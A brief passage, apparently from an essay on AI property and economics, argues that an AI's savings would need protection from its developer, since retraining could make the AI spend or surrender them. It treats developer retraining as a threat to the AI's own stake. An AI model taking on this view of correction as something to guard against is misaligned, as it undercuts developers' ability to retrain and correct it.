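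An AI's savings would also need protection from its developer. If a company could retrain an AI that owned property, it could make the AI spend its savings or hand them over. The AI's patience would then affect its long-run wealth only while the company left the AI unchanged.
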